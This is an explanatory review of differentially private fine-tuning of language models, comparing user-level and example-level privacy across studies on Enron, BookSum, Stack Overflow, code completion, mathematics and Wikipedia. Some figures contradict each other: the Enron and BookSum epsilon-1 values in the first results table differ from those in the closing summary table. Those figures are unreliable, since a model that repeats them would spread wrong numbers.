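Differential privacy greatly reduces model quality on Enron. Without noise, the model has a perplexity of 19.53, which means it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 5.1%. At an epsilon of 1, this probability falls to 2.8%. Most of the increase in perplexity occurs between no noise and an epsilon of 8, which adds nine points. Going from 8 to 1 adds fewer than seven.

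On BookSum, privacy appears to reduce model quality only slightly, especially with example sampling. This is partly because the example-sampling model without noise had already lost quality, since the contribution bound kept only ten records from each book. User sampling can draw on all of a book's records over the course of training, and without noise it reached 24.12. Compared with that result, example sampling at an epsilon of 8 is about 12% worse, rather than 5%. A company that wants to measure the full loss from user-level privacy should compare its private model with one trained on the whole log, because discarding records also reduces quality.

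BookSum also has only about 184 books, so a model probably could not learn much from them while hiding any one book's contribution at an epsilon of 1. If GPT-2 was already nearly as good at book summaries as fine-tuning could make it, a private model that had learned almost nothing would still look good in this table. The main results do not include GPT-2's perplexity before fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of the benefit of fine-tuning the private models kept. Private perplexity varies little, from 27.50 at an epsilon of 0.5 to about 27.00 at an epsilon of 8, which is consistent with there having been little to gain.

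Chua and colleagues then tuned both methods, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and clipping norm, and compared the best results.

| Epsilon | Enron, example sampling | Enron, user sampling | BookSum, example sampling | BookSum, user sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 | 27.50 | 27.43 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
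| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |

User sampling does better in seven of the eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.2 points. The paper describes it as consistently better, but these figures don't support a claim that strong. In the same paper's experiment on choosing records, example sampling with the ten longest emails per sender reached 28.23 at an epsilon of 8, which beats both entries in the last row for Enron. On BookSum at an epsilon of 1, two random records per book gave 27.30, almost the same as user sampling's 27.29.

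The tables also give a single number for each setting, without the spread over repeated runs. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a larger GPT-2 on Enron with three random seeds, the standard deviation ranged from about 0.6 to 2.7 points of perplexity across settings. Their set-up differed, but a gap of 0.2 on this kind of data could easily be chance. The choice of epsilon affects model quality far more than the choice between the two methods, and a trainer who already has example-level software loses little quality by using it.

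### The gain over no fine-tuning

Comparing a private model with one trained without noise shows how much privacy reduces quality. Charles and colleagues compared private models with the same model before fine-tuning, to measure the improvement from private fine-tuning. A company that would never train on its log without privacy may care more about this second comparison, since its alternative is to use the model without fine-tuning.

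They pretrained their 350-million-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web text, after removing near-duplicates of the Stack Overflow and CC-News data and every page from the same websites. Otherwise the model might already have been trained on the "private" text before fine-tuning, which would have made fine-tuning appear less useful than it is.

They then fine-tuned with budgets of 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 gradients per step, at epsilons from 1 to 64 on Stack Overflow and from 1 to 32 on CC-News. Private fine-tuning beat the untuned model in all settings. The paper plots the losses without listing their values, so the ranges given here are estimates from the plots' scales. Losses run from roughly 3.4 to 4.4 on Stack Overflow, or a perplexity of about 30 to 81, and from about 2.9 to 3.1 on CC-News, or a perplexity of about 18 to 22. Private data helped more on Stack Overflow, presumably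 because web text prepares a model better for news articles than for programmers' questions and answers.

On Stack Overflow, user sampling did at least as well as example sampling in every setting. Its lead was largest when epsilon was small and the compute budget was large. At any given epsilon, more compute helped user sampling more than example sampling. Further tuning on one person's data improved both methods' models about equally.

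The main comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned without privacy, so it shows that private training on Stack Overflow is better than no fine-tuning, but not what fraction of the possible gain it achieves. Chua and colleagues' main results include a model fine-tuned without noise but not the model before fine-tuning, so they show how much the noise reduces quality, but not how much private training improves the model.

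### Ten times as many users

The CC-News results also need caution because Charles and colleagues calculated the noise as if the dataset had ten times its 8,759 web domains. The model trained on the real data, but with less noise than 8,759 domains would require.

The assumption greatly affects the guarantee. In the earlier example of 1,000 users per step, a noise multiplier of 0.9 gives an epsilon of 4 if the log has 100,000 users, but above 50 if it has 10,000. The CC-News epsilons are estimates of what a news collection ten times the size might achieve if its extra domains were like the existing ones, and they are not guarantees for the domains in the dataset.

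Charles and colleagues repeated the experiment at an epsilon of 4 with the actual number of users and with 100 times as many. Example sampling gained more from additional users, while user sampling gained more from additional computation. Additional users probably help example sampling because two records from the same user rarely appear in the same batch when the log is very large. Example sampling then needs hardly more noise than it would to protect a single record, which removes its main disadvantage. A service with hundreds of millions of users and limited compute might therefore do better with example sampling, although neither group tested anything near that scale.

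The published accounts disagree about which method works better on CC-News when privacy is strict. According to the 2024 paper, user sampling outperforms example sampling in many settings, especially when privacy is strict (small epsilon) or the compute budget is large. In their 2025 post, Ganesh and Charles write that user sampling is better in most cases, but that example sampling was better, at least on CC-News, when they "wanted more privacy" or used little computation. Both accounts favour example sampling when computation is scarce.

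The post refers to the work by a new title, so it may describe revised experiments, or its wording may be a mistake. The other evidence supports the paper. User sampling's advantage grew as epsilon shrank on Stack Overflow and in the artificial averaging task, and the noise formula predicts the same pattern when a user's records are diverse. But none of that evidence comes from CC-News, so a trainer with a few thousand users has good reason to test both methods.

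### The missing comparison

To measure directly how much more user-level privacy reduces model quality than example-level privacy does, a researcher would train one model twice on the same records at the same epsilon, changing only whether the guarantee covers a user or an example. Such experiments on language models seem to be rare. Chua et al. and Charles et al. compare two ways of protecting users. Chen et al. use both units, but on different data, protecting users in Enron and single documents in OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. The closest experiment is Kaiser et al.'s comparison of patient-level and record-level guarantees on chest X-rays, but their patients had far fewer records than heavy chatbot users would.

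Suppose a trainer uses example sampling for 2,000 steps, includes each record in each batch with a probability of 1%, and sets delta to one in a million. The table gives the approximate noise multiplier needed to protect one record and to protect a user with ten records.

| Epsilon | One record | A user's ten records | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.7 | 3.0 | about 4 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 19 | about 9 |

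Protecting a user takes about four times as much noise as protecting a single record at an epsilon of 8, and about nine times as much at an epsilon of 1. The gap widens as the target gets stricter because, under heavy noise, no single step reveals much, and the privacy loss depends on the user's total contribution over the whole run, which is ten times that of one record. These multipliers do not translate directly into perplexity, because a trainer can respond to more noise with larger batches, fewer steps or a different learning rate.

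Chen and colleagues' results also show how much the model's quality depends on its pretraining data. They trained GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, from scratch on public text and then fine-tuned its last layers privately. For Enron, they kept only sent mail, about 80,000 emails from 148 users. The table gives test perplexity for models pretrained on two mixtures of public text, one that weighted the 16 collections equally and one chosen privately to suit the emails.

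| Public training text | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture | 19.88 | 19.18 | 18.24 |
| Mixture chosen for the emails | 16.78 | 16.44 | 15.71 |

The tailored-mixture model at an epsilon of 1 is better than the equal-mixture model at an epsilon of 5. Choosing better public text lowered perplexity by about 16% at an epsilon of 1, while relaxing epsilon from 1 to 5 lowered it by only 8%. Choosing the mixture did not raise epsilon, because the researchers used some users' emails to choose it and other users' emails for fine-tuning, so each user's guarantee had to cover only one step.

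On OpenWebMath, with an example-level guarantee, the equal-mixture model had a perplexity of 14.05 at an epsilon of 1 and 14.02 at an epsilon of 5. A model that gained almost nothing from the private data at either setting would also show little difference, so this result is not evidence that example-level privacy has little effect on model quality. The tailored mixture reached 12.22 at an epsilon of 1, so there was room for improvement, but raising epsilon to 5 lowered the equal-mixture model's perplexity by only 0.03.

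### Results for single records

Other recent work protects single records, and its results are often encouraging. None of them carries over to a user with many records.

*Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026), by Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, is the closest study to training on interaction logs. They fine-tuned Mellum, a code-completion model with 4 billion weights, on the company's internal code. The privacy guarantee applies to each training instance of up to 8,192 tokens, with an epsilon of about 30. They scored completions by overlap with the real code, by another language model's judgement and by the longest run of matching lines.

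| Model | Overlap (ChrF++) | Judge's score | Matching lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 69.3 | 0.676 | 0.532 |
| Private, 80,000 instances | 74.8 | 0.730 | 0.613 |
| Not private, 8 million instances | 75.3 | 0.753 | 0.643 |

The private model achieved 92% of the gain in overlap and 70% to 73% of the gain on the other two measures, although it learned from only a hundredth as much data. The gap is therefore not due to noise alone.

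The formal guarantee is very weak, because at an epsilon of 30 the factor e^ε in the definition is about ten trillion. Grigorenko and colleagues defend the setting with the results of an attack meant to detect whether an instance was in the training data. The attack's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.606 with private training. The private model's smaller training set may account for some of that fall, and a stronger attack might do better. They tested the attack only on single instances, so it remains unknown whether someone could detect a programmer who wrote thousands of them. JetBrains has not deployed this research model, and its training data did not come from customers.

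Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, using reinforcement learning that protected each mathematics problem individually at an epsilon of 8. The model kept 85% of the improvement from non-private training on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 90% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The improvements were small, however. The reward signal added 2.65 percentage points of accuracy on MATH and 3.24 on GSM8K, so privacy lowered accuracy by about half a point or less. When the researchers also gave credit for correct answers in the wrong format, the gain on MATH shrank to 1.3 points.

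On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, the private model kept only 45% of the improvement, and a non-private run with the same settings scored 5.8 points higher. Zhao and colleagues explain that noise shortens each useful training step, which does the most harm where the model has the most left to learn. If so, the good results on mathematics partly reflect how little this small model could improve there. That would also explain why the noise for an epsilon of 1 lowered accuracy on MATH by only about 0.6 points, and at most 1.2.

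The type of training mattered too. Zhao and colleagues also trained the model privately to imitate worked solutions, with the same epsilon and problems. Imitation produced no detectable improvement over the starting model on either mathematics set. On CommonsenseQA, where the model only had to imitate a four-token answer, it did as well as reinforcement learning. An epsilon that suits one training method can therefore be too strict for another on the same data.

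All these models had learned from public text without noise before private training began. Google instead trained VaultGemma, an open model with a billion weights, with differential privacy from the start. Its epsilon is 2, and the privacy unit is one training sequence. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) describes its performance on standard benchmarks as similar to that of GPT-2 XL, a somewhat larger model from 2019. VaultGemma lacks the noiseless pretraining that makes the quality loss from private fine-tuning look small.

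### Factual errors

A model can have good perplexity and still get facts wrong. Ramesh and colleagues tested this with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights whose public training data ends in 2020. They fine-tuned it on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 newer ones about AI and 231 about science, with a 512-token sequence as the privacy unit. They then gave the model an article's title and asked it for the article.

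Software scored each generated article by splitting it into individual claims and using another language model to check them against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of correct claims.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| No differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |

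Fine-tuning without privacy raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points. At an epsilon of 16, the gain was about 1 point on the AI articles and 1.5 on the science articles. At an epsilon of 8, the model was slightly less accurate on the AI articles than before fine-tuning, although that difference could be noise. On many science topics, the private model at an epsilon of 16 had lower perplexity than the non-private one, so ranking the two by perplexity alone would have put them in the wrong order.

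The model used for automated scoring often disagreed with people about whether the source supported a claim, so five computer science students rated claims from a sample of the AI articles. Among the better articles, they judged that the source supported 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the private model's (epsilon = 16). The sample was only 30 articles, but the non-private model also scored higher in the automated scoring.

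Private training seems to cause factual errors by spreading probability over more possible next words, which makes wrong names and dates more likely. The private models wrote false statements in place of facts they had failed to learn, rather than simply leaving them out. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant damage to facts the model had learned before private training, so the errors mainly concern new information.

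They also found that a fact had to recur several times in the training data before a private model learned it. With smaller epsilons, the model did not learn the fact even at the highest frequencies they tested. The repetitions can all come from one person under an example-level guarantee, but under a user-level guarantee they would have to come from many people, because the method hides anything that depends on one user. This protects a patient's diagnosis, as intended, but it also keeps the model from learning a useful correction that one expert typed into fifty chats. No experiment has yet measured factual errors under both guarantees, and the error rate for user-level training could be higher than those in the table without showing up in the perplexity results.

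### Results side by side

The next table gives the main results, in perplexity unless the entry names another measure. The models, test texts and scales differ between rows, so only the last two columns of the same row are comparable. Three studies used Enron emails, two protecting senders and one protecting single emails. Each used a different version of the dataset and a different model, so their rows do not show how the choice of protected unit affects model quality.

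| Study | Model | Data | Unit | Epsilon | Private result | Non-private result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and colleagues, example sampling | GPT-2 small, 125 million | Enron | email sender | 8 | 28.51 | 19.53 |
| Same | Same | Enron | email sender | 1 | 35.23 | 19.53 |
| Same | Same | BookSum | book | 8 | 27.00 | 25.62 |
| Same | Same | BookSum | book | 1 | 27.31 | 25.62 |
| Charles and colleagues | 350 million | Stack Overflow | site user | 1 to 64 | lower loss than the untuned model | none in main comparison |
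| Chen and colleagues, tailored mixture | GPT-2 medium, 355 million | Enron, sent mail | email sender | 1 | 16.78 | none in main comparison |
| Same | Same | OpenWebMath | document | 1 | 12.22 | none in main comparison |
| Kandpal and colleagues | GPT-Neo, 125 million | Enron | email | 2 | 16.0 | 11.4 |
| Grigorenko and colleagues | Mellum, 4 billion | JetBrains code | training instance | about 30 | 74.8 (ChrF++) | 75.3 (ChrF++) |
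| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | MATH | problem | 8 | 85% of the non-private gain | 100%, by definition |
| Same | Same | CommonsenseQA | question | 8 | 45% of the non-private gain | 100%, by definition |
| Ramesh and colleagues | GPT-J, 6 billion | Wikipedia, AI articles | 512-token sequence | 8 | 31.6% of claims correct | 37.7% of claims correct |
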